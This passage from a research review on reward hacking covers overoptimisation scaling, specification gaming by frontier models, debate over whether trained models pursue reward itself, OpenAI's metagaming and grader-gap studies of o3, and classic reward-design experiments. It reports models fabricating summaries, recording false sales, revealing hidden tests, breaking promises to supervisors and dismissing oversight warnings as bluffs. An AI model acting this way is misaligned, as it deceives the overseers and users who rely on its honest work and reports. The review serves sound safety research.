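where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is much larger than log(pM), the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and further optimisation risks raising only the errors.

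To test this, they trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. With the smallest proxy, the peak true reward closely followed the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.992. Log M fitted almost as well (0.990), while the square root of M fitted much worse (0.803). They optimised only by choosing among or reweighting outputs from a fixed policy, so it isn't certain that the same law holds for policy-gradient training.

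If it does, reward models have to improve quickly just to keep up. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so doubling n adds about 0.7. Doubling the number of comparisons also adds about 0.7 to the divergence they can support. A developer who searches twice as many outputs therefore needs about twice as many comparisons to avoid passing the peak.

Collecting new judgements during training might work better than collecting them all at the start. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers retrain the reward model k times, at equal distances, the gain in true reward becomes d(α − β log d + β log k). By this formula, with four rounds the gain would peak at four times the distance and be four times as high. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues warn that it must fail beyond some number of rounds.

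A reward that developers keep correcting may stay acceptable as optimisers improve. But developers can correct only the flaws they notice, and some rewards, such as an old set of unit tests, may stay in use uncorrected for years.

### Exploits in recent models

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested finished models in eight settings where an unintended action scores well. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. The checking script tests only whether each file has a summary of 200 to 500 characters. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script and made up a summary of the missing article. In another setting, a sales agent can meet its quota only by recording a sale it shouldn't. Every frontier model they tested used exploits at least some of the time in most of the settings.

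They also compared four open models with later versions that had gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later version used exploits more often, by between 32 and 170 per cent. An increase of 170 per cent would raise a rate of 10 per cent to 27 per cent. The smallest increase was in an OLMo model that had learned to copy other models' reasoning before this training. On average, the rate rose by 301 per cent in coding settings and by 43 per cent elsewhere.

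Part of the increase comes from greater ability. Some earlier versions made too little progress on the summarising task to be able to cheat. The later versions also wrote more often that they could score well without doing the task, though the earlier ones may have noticed this without writing it down.

More reasoning when answering a question had a weaker effect. All six models with adjustable effort used exploits more often at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the error bars. The two Claude models in this comparison used exploits at least as often with no reasoning as at high effort.

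Ability can't be the whole explanation, because telling the models not to use the exploit didn't make them less able to cheat, yet it lowered the rate in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Rates also varied between developers, with Grok 4 the highest and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 the lowest. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't examine how the companies had trained these models, so they don't know whether the models learned to exploit flawed rewards in training or picked up a style of reasoning that leads to exploits.

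A June 2026 evaluation shows how much exploits can affect measured capability. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that it completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and once extracted hidden source code with information about the expected answer.

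METR normally counts attempts where the model cheated as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to about 270 hours, The Decoder reports. That is well outside the range where METR trusts its test, because only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Neither figure cleanly measures what the model can do without cheating. The lower one gives no credit for tasks that the model cheated on but might have solved honestly.

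Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly what Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, scored. So by METR's usual method, the model with the record rate of cheating was no more capable than some earlier models. METR also doesn't think GPT-5.6 Sol is far ahead of other leading models.

### Finding more exploits without nearing the optimum

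These results support the claim that recent models find and use more exploits, but they don't show that the models are closer to the optimum of their training rewards. Both tests used finished models on new tasks, with scores that played no part in the models' training. A model could use exploits in every task even if its training run ended far below the maximum reward.

The objection can be made without claiming that training reaches the optimum. A stronger optimiser only has to find some exploit that scores higher than honest work. The trash-collecting robot does this when it hides trash under the sofa, even though it never finds the higher-scoring button. Turner's point that training explores too little to reach the optimum therefore doesn't answer this weaker version of the objection.

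The weaker version is also consistent with sudden shifts. In the first coding example, the initial policy tampered with the tests once in a billion attempts, so a run of ten million samples had about a 1 per cent chance of including a case. If a more capable initial policy tampered ten times as often, the chance would be about 10 per cent. At a hundred times as often, it would be 63 per cent, and at a thousand times, a case would be almost certain. A series of similar-looking improvements in the model can therefore take an exploit from absent in nearly every run to present in nearly every run. This may not be what happened in Pan and colleagues' experiments, but it would look similar to a developer.

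Greater capability can also make exploits less frequent after training, because a more capable model solves more tasks honestly. Suppose honest solutions and exploits both earn a reward of 1. A weak model solves a task honestly 1 per cent of the time and exploits it 0.1 per cent of the time, while a stronger model does so 50 per cent and 1 per cent of the time. If training preserves the ratio of honest solutions to exploits, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem, the weak model ends up using the exploit in about 9 per cent of its attempts. The strong model uses it in only about 2 per cent, despite starting with ten times the exploit rate. This protection fails if the exploit earns even slightly more than an honest solution and training goes on for long enough.

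A stronger optimiser may even get past a flaw that traps a weaker one. In the modified coding example, a weak optimiser may get stuck on tampering, while a stronger one may go on to write the fast, honest programs that score highest. Someone who judged this reward by the policies it produces today would reject it, even though it might produce honest policies next year with a stronger optimiser.

Without the claim about the optimum, the objection gives us less reason to judge a reward by its optimum. It is mainly a reason to ask what stronger training would produce from the same reward, which is still a question about trained policies. Focusing on the optimum can even draw attention to the wrong flaw. A designer who looked only for the trash robot's highest-scoring behaviour would guard the button and overlook the sofa.

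But a designer can work out which behaviours score highly before training anything. The robot's owner could have listed everything that earns more than the 1 point for putting trash in the bin. That list would include the button and the sofa, even though robots might not find either for several years.

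## Whether trained models come to pursue the reward itself

In the examples so far, training reinforces an exploit only after the policy has found it by chance. A model that aims at its grader's approval could instead work out what the grader rewards and do it, even if it never did anything similar in training.

Suppose, as in the first coding example, that the initial policy overwrites the test harness once in a billion attempts. A run of ten million samples would probably contain no cases. Now suppose that earlier training has taught the model to reason about what the grader checks in 1 per cent of its attempts, and that one in a hundred of those attempts overwrites the harness. The exploit rate is then one in 10,000, and the same run would contain about a thousand cases. After training, the model could exploit a new grader in the same way.

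This makes the reward's optimum relevant again, though the model would aim at the reward it believes in, which may differ from the real one, and could choose only among plans it can think of and carry out. But Turner's advice not to worry about the optimum assumes that training won't produce a maximiser. If it does, even flaws that no training run sampled could matter.

### Turner's test and his later corrections

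Under Turner's test, an agent is a reward optimizer if it reliably picks reward over the finished task when it can't have both. The owner of the trash-collecting robot could test it by letting it choose between pressing the button with trash still on the floor and binning the trash with the button disconnected. Because the test is about choices, an agent could meet it without representing reward anywhere in its network.

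By 2025, people were asking Turner whether the frequent exploits in language models had proved him wrong. He drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had failed, then decided his essay had never been about exploits. He argues that the term "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In reward optimisation, a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by making the reward function always return its maximum. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended way to score well, for example by hard-coding the answers to unit tests. Turner says the behaviour people have seen in language models is almost entirely specification gaming, which a model can learn without pursuing reward for its own sake.

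This distinction can be hard to apply. A model that overwrites a test harness changes the process that sets its reward, which sounds like reward optimisation but may only be a habit. Turner himself says nobody knows how to test reliably why a model acted as it did. Even if a model writes that it should do something to get higher reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in its training text. Or it may want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

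Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, and has withdrawn one of his arguments from that year. He had argued that reward-seeking would have to appear early in training to become a system's main goal, and that a system wouldn't know about reward that early, just as people come to love their friends long before they learn how the brain's reward system works. But a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. It may also have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems pursue reward, and act accordingly. Turner adds that it would probably be easy to deliberately make a model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

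He still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously, and he has published conditions that would prove him wrong. Somebody would have to report credible evidence of a system that chooses reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time, across diverse tasks. The behaviour would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that teach the model to maximise reward. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. To disprove a further prediction, researchers would have to show that the model isn't just imitating stories about misaligned AI, which they could do by repeating the result with a model that had never read about AI.

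These conditions are demanding. A model that chose reward over the task 30 per cent of the time would alarm most developers, but it wouldn't count against Turner's prediction.

As evidence for his view, Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study in which Anthropic researchers tried to lead the company's model Claude gradually towards rewriting its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Even if the count were several times higher, tampering would still have been very rare.

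The low rate suggests that the model had no strong habit of tampering in that environment. It doesn't show what would happen if training went on to reward tampering. At the same rate, a run of 100,000 samples would include about 24 cases, each of which training could reinforce. A model that wanted reward might also avoid tampering because it expected someone to notice. As Turner says, the study tested only tampering. A model could also pursue reward by choosing ordinary actions because it expects them to score well.

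### Models that plan or learn while they run

Turner limits his original argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a learned model of what their actions will lead to. The writer Gwern objects that the training method doesn't limit what the trained network can do, because a simple learning rule can produce a much more sophisticated learner. Evolution works by trial and error, but it produced animals that learn within a lifetime, and some that plan. Policy gradients could similarly train a network that learns from the text in its context, or that compares several plans and picks the one it predicts will score best. Another commenter in the same discussion warned against concluding that policy gradients can never produce an optimiser just because each update only makes rewarded outputs more likely.

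Gwern and Turner disagree even about AlphaZero. The program uses the results of its games to train a network that judges positions, then uses the network to guide a search through possible moves. Turner says the whole system may be aiming at something that accompanied reward in training, such as winning or capturing pieces, rather than at the reward signal. He would agree with Gwern if most of the program's strength came from a search that used the reward directly. Gwern answers that a long enough search reaches finished games, where the true result corrects the network's mistakes. Search programs for Go and chess are known for giving up territory or pieces when they are ahead, because the margin of victory doesn't affect their reward.

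Gwern's argument is strongest where a search can check the true reward, as in a board game. A language model usually can't get a score from its grader while it works, although a coding agent that can run the tests comes close. Without such feedback, a model that plans has to rely on its beliefs about the grader, so it could pursue reward only as well as it can guess what the grader will reward.

A commenter who had worked on the neuroscience of decision-making agreed with Gwern. He thinks people do optimise for reward but do it badly, because they estimate future reward from a few vivid outcomes, and he expects more capable planners to do it better. He admits that his answer rests on theory. The theory is hard to test on people, because a bad estimate of future reward could explain almost any choice, including that of the soldier in Turner's example who falls on a grenade.

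### Reasoning about graders

Language models provide more direct evidence, since many of them write out their reasoning before they act. In March 2026, OpenAI described a habit it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move.

The researchers studied part of the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before it had any safety training. On tests of whether a model will lie or cheat, the share of transcripts in which o3 wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent over this period. o3 never wrote this on engineering tasks, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the increase, because in one test metagaming became steadily more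 common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

More reasoning about reward didn't necessarily change what the model did. In one test, o3 answered a private survey that would help decide which powers it got, and then had to give a copy to a safety board. As training went on, it considered a wider range of ideas about what the test rewarded, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the beginning. The researchers also saw very few successful hacks in the training environments over this period, so the habit of reasoning about reward seems to have grown without much reinforcement from them.

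Safety training had mixed effects. In a test where the model could falsify regulatory logs, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent of samples at the end of this period to 2.7 per cent in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. In a test where the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misaligned actions from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. The OpenAI researchers add that, where metagaming fell, the model may simply have stopped writing such thoughts down.

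One critic objects that the definition of metagaming depends on what the prompt's author intended. Someone who sets a coding task may want the model to think about how they will judge the work, since that is part of doing it well, while another author may regard the same thought as stepping outside the scenario. The model sees only the text. This makes metagaming hard to count precisely, but it is clearer when a model looks for ways to satisfy a grader against the user's wishes.

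### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for such cases by changing a model's beliefs about the grader. The group, from OpenAI and Apollo Research (which studies deceptive behaviour in AI), reasons that a reward-seeking model should behave differently when those beliefs change.

The obvious way to test whether a model pursues reward is to describe a grader in the prompt. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late version of o3 without safety training answered 4. When researchers varied the test, the same version sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt included a warning that people would review its reasoning. In some cases it concluded that the warning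 was a bluff.

But a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a model chose what the user wanted because it thought the real graders would reward this, so it looked loyal to the user while still trying to please a grader.

They therefore give the model the belief by fine-tuning it on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, set in a world where the belief is true. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI system acting on that information, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

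Describing only the grader's preference wasn't enough to show whether a model was trying to please the grader. Suppose a model learns that graders prefer list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) to ordinary loops. If it starts writing comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early experiments. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law required comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must want them too.

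Their solution was to give the grader and a rival opposite preferences. They fine-tune two copies of the same model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers some feature f and the rival prefers its opposite, and in the other copy's documents these preferences are reversed. The grader gap is

R(grader prefers f, rival prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, rival prefers f)

where R is the share of outputs that contain f. If the first copy writes comprehensions 90 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that follows the rival has a negative gap.

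Gaps in percentage points can mislead when a rate is near 0 or 100 per cent, because the rate has little room to move. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues therefore replace each rate R with its log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), before subtracting. Moving from 50 to 60 per cent multiplies the odds by 1.5, while moving from 89 to 99 per cent multiplies them by about 12.

### Checking the measure on models with known aims

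To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. One learned to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the measure identified the right party for all three. On the three other coding tests, however, the version that had learned to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. They attribute this to weak training, because the original model already favoured the grader and this version had moved towards users by comparison. Changes in the gap therefore look more reliable than its absolute size.

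They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to hack. Redwood had rewarded the models for passing unit tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. The average grader gap on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. This fits Redwood's impression that the hacking training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

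The documents never mentioned editing test files. Yet after training that rewarded one way of cheating, the models gave more weight to a grader's preferences about coding style. This suggests that reinforcing an exploit can strengthen a broader tendency to do what graders reward, although the effect differed greatly in size between the two models.

### The grader gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then measured four checkpoints from the capabilities training of o3. They compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features of coding style and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

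On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between other parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints hadn't just become more responsive to any authority in the documents. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but weaker and less consistent on ordinary programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma.

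The coding features were deliberately trivial, but Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one task, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then can't finish its work without that tool. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

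| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points at the early checkpoint to 78 at the late one. The belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. In a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap was also small early in training and large later.

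The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before the fine-tuning, so that rate is not evidence that the documents taught it to lie. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty had a larger effect, making it break its promise far less often. A developer could find it encouraging that a change of belief was enough to make the model behave much better. But a model that is honest for this reason may stop being honest if it comes to believe that the grader rewards something else.

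### Other explanations for the gap

Later checkpoints might be better at absorbing the documents. The flat results for the other pairs count against this but don't rule it out. Suppose a model always favours the grader but has no preference between users and the leadership. If it absorbs twice as much from the documents late in training, its grader gap may double while its gap between users and the leadership stays at zero. Højmark and colleagues considered better absorption, longer reasoning and several other explanations, and found that none adequately accounted for the change.

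Some of the documents may also be more believable than others. A commenter pointed out that a firm policy on quotation marks would be strange for a company's leadership, whereas a grader could plausibly check them. Højmark and colleagues reply that such differences can bias the size of a gap but can't explain why the gap changes between checkpoints, because every checkpoint was given the same documents. This is mostly convincing, but a more capable checkpoint might be better at detecting implausible claims.

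A model might also follow the grader because it takes the grader's preferences as evidence of what whoever wrote the exercise wants. The paired design rules out that the model is serving the named rival, but it doesn't rule out this explanation, because the exercise's writer is neither the user nor the leadership in the documents. Højmark and colleagues accept that some party they didn't test could have a stronger influence than the grader. Similarly, a student who writes what the examiner wants in a school exam may just be doing the task as they understand it.

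Other critics question how far the result applies outside tests. The blogger who objected to the definition of metagaming accepts that models adapt to what they believe graders want, but finds that they rarely cheat in everyday work. He suggests that they pursue reward flexibly when a task looks like a graded exercise, and that elsewhere training mostly leaves them with fixed habits, such as irritating phrases they keep using even when a user objects. Others, however, report frequent cheating in ordinary coding work, especially on long tasks with little supervision.

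Evidence from inside a model partly supports the blogger. When researchers at Anthropic suppressed one model's internal signals of grader awareness, the model earned less reward in training environments. But most of the changes were in superficial habits of style and presentation. This fits the view of Højmark and colleagues that a model may seek reward in some kinds of situations but not others, for example in coding tasks but not in conversation.

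The o3 results also come from one training run, mostly on short and simple tasks, and from checkpoints without the safety training that the released model received. The 33-point gap in the original gpt-oss-120b shows that a released model can also favour the grader in this test, but it doesn't show how strongly the released o3 would.

### Approval as an end and as a means

Even if all these alternative explanations fail, the measure doesn't settle Turner's claim that models won't come to value reward above everything else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains that its definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Both kinds of model would follow the grader in these experiments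 and could produce the same gap.

The honesty experiment comes close to meeting one of Turner's conditions. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it kept its promise in 91 per cent of cases and so gave up the task. That looks like choosing reward over the task. But Turner asks for the same choice across diverse tasks, and the model only did what it thought would score well, without trying to influence the reward signal.

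Whether a model pursues approval as an end or as a means matters most to a developer when the grader loses its power over the model. At that point, a model that pursues approval as a means has no further reason to please the grader, while one that pursues it as an end might still try to earn it, or try to take control of the grader. While the grader still has power, either model could look for high-scoring behaviour that training never sampled.

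## Using trained policies to test a reward

To judge a reward by the policies it produces, a developer has to fix an initial policy, an algorithm, a set of prompts and a training budget, then run the training and examine the resulting policy. Researchers ran tests like this long before they trained language models with rewards, mostly to find out which reward made a learner perform best. Good performance isn't the same as safety, but tests for safety use much the same method and have much the same weaknesses.

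### The best reward for a limited learner

Designers usually give an agent a reward that expresses what they want from it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, keep the two apart. The designer has a fitness function F, which scores the agent's whole history h, including its mistakes while learning. The agent learns from a reward function r instead. For a given agent and a given range of environments, the optimal reward function is the candidate r with the highest value of

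E[ F(h) ], where h is the history of the agent as it learns from r

The definition doesn't require r to resemble F. A reward can be optimal in this sense even if an agent that maximised it perfectly would have low fitness.

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated animal lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 for every step on which it isn't hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal can't eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The animal learned by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state.

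The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 1.0 for being only thirsty and 0.5 for being neither. A hungry animal lost an extra 0.04 for being thirsty, although the designer doesn't care about thirst. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst also penalized hungry animals for being thirsty. The size of the penalty mattered too, because some reward functions made drinking so attractive that the animal seldom ate.

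A reward that copied fitness, with a positive number for being fed and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues think this is because a reward of zero doesn't push the animal to explore, while a slightly negative one does. The animal's estimates of each action's value start near zero, so a negative reward makes the actions it has tried look worse than those it hasn't.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested whether the benefit of replacing the designer's reward with a different one depends on the agent's limits. A simulated bird looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and each time it eats one, another appears in a different corridor. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, so if no worm is within range, every plan scores zero and it picks one at random. Sorg and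 colleagues added a bonus for actions that the bird hadn't taken recently in its current state, and tuned the reward separately for each planning depth. At intermediate depths the bonus helped, sometimes as much as two more steps of planning would have. At a depth of eight, the bird could plan a route to any worm, and no bonus improved on the designer's reward.

In a second version, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but could see a worm only when standing on it. With the designer's reward, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, whereas it would have eaten one every 167 steps by moving at random. With the best bonus, it ate one every 13 steps. An agent that kept track of where the worm might be ate one every nine.

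Someone who judged that last reward by its optimum would have good reason to reject it. It gives 0.147 for being fed and 0.989 × (1 − 1/c) for an action last taken c steps ago. Stretching the gap between repeats from 10 steps to 20 therefore adds about 0.05 per step, while eating a worm every nine steps adds only about 0.016. A perfect maximiser might well neglect the worms to keep its actions varied, even though the limited bird used the same bonus to find them.

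Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's. If they are right, a reward tuned for a weak learner becomes less useful as the learner improves, and the bird's bonus suggests that it could become harmful. One response is to keep adjusting the reward during the agent's lifetime, and *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method for doing this.

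### Reward models as teachers

Language-model training is limited in a different way, because it often stops after a few passes over the prompts. Razin and colleagues tested how much this matters in experiments that accompany their theorem on reward variance. They started from Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true reward.

They then trained five proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM. The models differed in how many of these comparisons were between the policy's own outputs, from none to all. A sixth proxy used ArmoRM's scores, pushed closer together but kept in the same order. Finally, they put all the rewards on the same scale, so that none had a high variance just because its numbers were bigger.

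| Reward used in training | Variance under the initial policy | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on none of them | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward ranked every pair of outputs correctly, yet training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes, even training on the true reward itself was less effective than training on one of the proxies. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come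 from a handful of rewards, one of which Razin and colleagues designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general.

The ranking also depended on the training budget. In longer runs on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall as the policy began to exploit the proxy's errors. A developer who compared rewards after one pass might therefore choose a proxy that would look worse after six passes.

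How well a reward works also depends on how the developer uses it. If the developer uses it only to pick the best of several outputs, only the order of the scores matters. The compressed reward keeps that order, so it works as well as the true one for this purpose, even though it can work poorly for training.

Razin and colleagues also trained several language models with four public reward models, whose scores on the benchmark RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed between language models. The lowest-scoring one gave rewards with the highest variance under every initial policy, and training with it raised the proxy reward the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

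### Predicting the result without training

Training a policy with every candidate reward takes a lot of compute, so developers would like a test that predicts the outcome with less. They usually use benchmark accuracy, but it can be misleading. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policy performance after training.

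Shang and colleagues tried to improve on accuracy with their theory of harmful and benign errors. Each test example has one preferred output and several rejected ones. Ordinary accuracy counts the example as correct if the preferred output gets the highest proxy reward. Their harm-aware accuracy counts it as correct if

highest reward of a rejected output < max(reward of the preferred output, policy's average reward)

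Suppose the policy's average proxy reward on a prompt is 0.6, and a reward model gives the preferred output 0.3 and a rejected one 0.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. Harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because the rejected output scores below average, so its own reward won't make it more common. If the rejected output scored 0.7, both measures would count an error. However, harm-aware accuracy doesn't account for the fact that training also pushes down the preferred output's probability, which does harm if that output is the best answer available.

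Shang and colleagues tested harm-aware accuracy by training four language models, each with 1 to 3 billion parameters, three times with each of 13 reward models, for 156 runs in all. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. It also usually led to lower regret, the share of the best available gain that a developer loses by choosing the reward model that scores highest on a given measure. Giving more weight to outputs that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

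Even so, the correlation with the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Shang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Test examples record which output is better but not by how much, so no measure based on them can fully capture the size of the differences that drive training. Benchmarks also often lack the prompts and outputs that matter in a given run. Accuracy on a public benchmark predicted the results much less well than accuracy on the training prompts.

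*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one good answer out of four, mostly using unpublished prompts written by people. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Some questions have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, the score partly depends on whether the reward gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap among right ones, because a reward model that strongly preferred "red" to "green" would teach a policy to give less varied answers.

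Malik and colleagues found that the scores strongly predicted how well a reward model would pick the best of several outputs. The scores were also useful for PPO training, but a high score didn't guarantee a good policy. Performance could drop significantly unless developers had built the reward model and the policy from related models. They therefore advise against simply taking the top-scoring reward model. A mismatch may matter partly because the reward model has to judge unfamiliar outputs. Razin and colleagues similarly found that reward models trained policies poorly, and tended to cause reward hacking, when they were accurate on other models' outputs but not on the policy's own.

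### Rewards that suit only one learner

If no benchmark predicts the result well, developers have to train policies, look at them and adjust the reward, as is already common practice. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. A reward designed this way may come to suit the learner used in the trials and fail with others.

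Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit to a learner if some other reward does worse with that learner but better across a wider range of learners. A learner here includes the algorithm, its settings and the environment. The term is an analogy with a model that does well on its training data and badly on new data.

Researchers tested whether a reward's performance depends on the learner, using 5,196 rewards in a version of the hunger-and-thirst task. They trained Q-learning agents with different learning rates and discount factors, and also used three deep-learning methods, including PPO. They normally trained ten agents per setting and scored them by their total time fed during training. Some rewards did very well with one learner and badly with another, and the rankings of rewards for different learners were largely uncorrelated.

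The scores covered all of training, so a reward that agents learned from slowly could rank low even if it eventually produced a good policy. Learning speed does matter to a developer with a fixed budget, though. Chance must also have affected the rankings somewhat, because there were thousands of similar rewards and only ten agents for each.

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward, and to train the best agent they could. Of these experts, 68 per cent overfitted their reward to their algorithm or its settings. Although the task was a simple grid, 53 per cent wrote a reward whose optimal policy differed significantly from what they wanted.

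The experts tended to rate how good each situation was, whereas the algorithm adds the ratings up over time. Suppose an expert gives seemingly sensible ratings of 1 for being fed, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being both hungry and thirsty. An animal that travels between food and water, and is fed 20 per cent of the time, hungry but not thirsty 30 per cent and both hungry and thirsty 50 per cent, earns an average of 0.35 per step. An animal that never eats, but stays by the water and drinks forever, earns at least 0.45.

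A short training run might not reveal this flaw, because the agent may happen to find food before it learns that staying put yields more reward. Working out the optimal policy does reveal it, and this is easy in a small grid. So even people who care only about the trained policy have a reason to check the optimum when they can.

A reward tuned on one learner can still work elsewhere. In another experiment by Sorg and colleagues, an agent couldn't model a dark room in the middle of its world, and with the best reward it learned to avoid places where its predictions kept failing. They then moved the same type of agent to a world with a strong wind that it modelled badly. With the reward tuned for the dark room, the agent earned 0.078 worms per step, almost as many as the 0.081 with a reward tuned for the wind and far more than the 0.034 with the designer's own reward. The agent had the same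 kind of weakness in both worlds, which suggests that a tuned reward may carry over when the weakness it compensates for stays the same.

### What a well-behaved policy leaves open

A policy that behaves well at the end of a test might behave badly after more training. In the earlier case of an honest answer worth 0.9 and an exploit worth 1.0, suppose the initial policy writes the exploit 1 per cent of the time. The rate rises to only 2 per cent after 257 units of time, but reaches 50 per cent after another 284.

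Measuring the exploit rate several times during training gives more warning than measuring it once at the end. In this example, one divided by the exploit rate falls in nearly a straight line, from 100 to 50 over the first 257 units. Extending the line to zero gives about 514 units, close to when the exploit takes over. Other algorithms would produce a different curve, and the extrapolation requires precise measurements. If reviewers read 1,000 answers at each point, they would expect about 10 exploits the first time and 20 the second, and chance alone could occasionally produce that difference.

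Finding no exploits in a large sample of answers doesn't rule them out. If reviewers find none in 10,000 answers, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a training run that draws ten million samples would include about 3,000 exploits and could reinforce each of them. A single run can also miss an exploit that other runs would learn. If a quarter of runs learn an exploit, as in the experiment with the overwritten test harness, a developer needs 11 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

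A test on today's initial policy is also weak evidence about a stronger one, which may write the exploit far more often. Testing a series of smaller models can reveal a trend, but the trend may not continue, given the sudden shifts that Pan and colleagues found.

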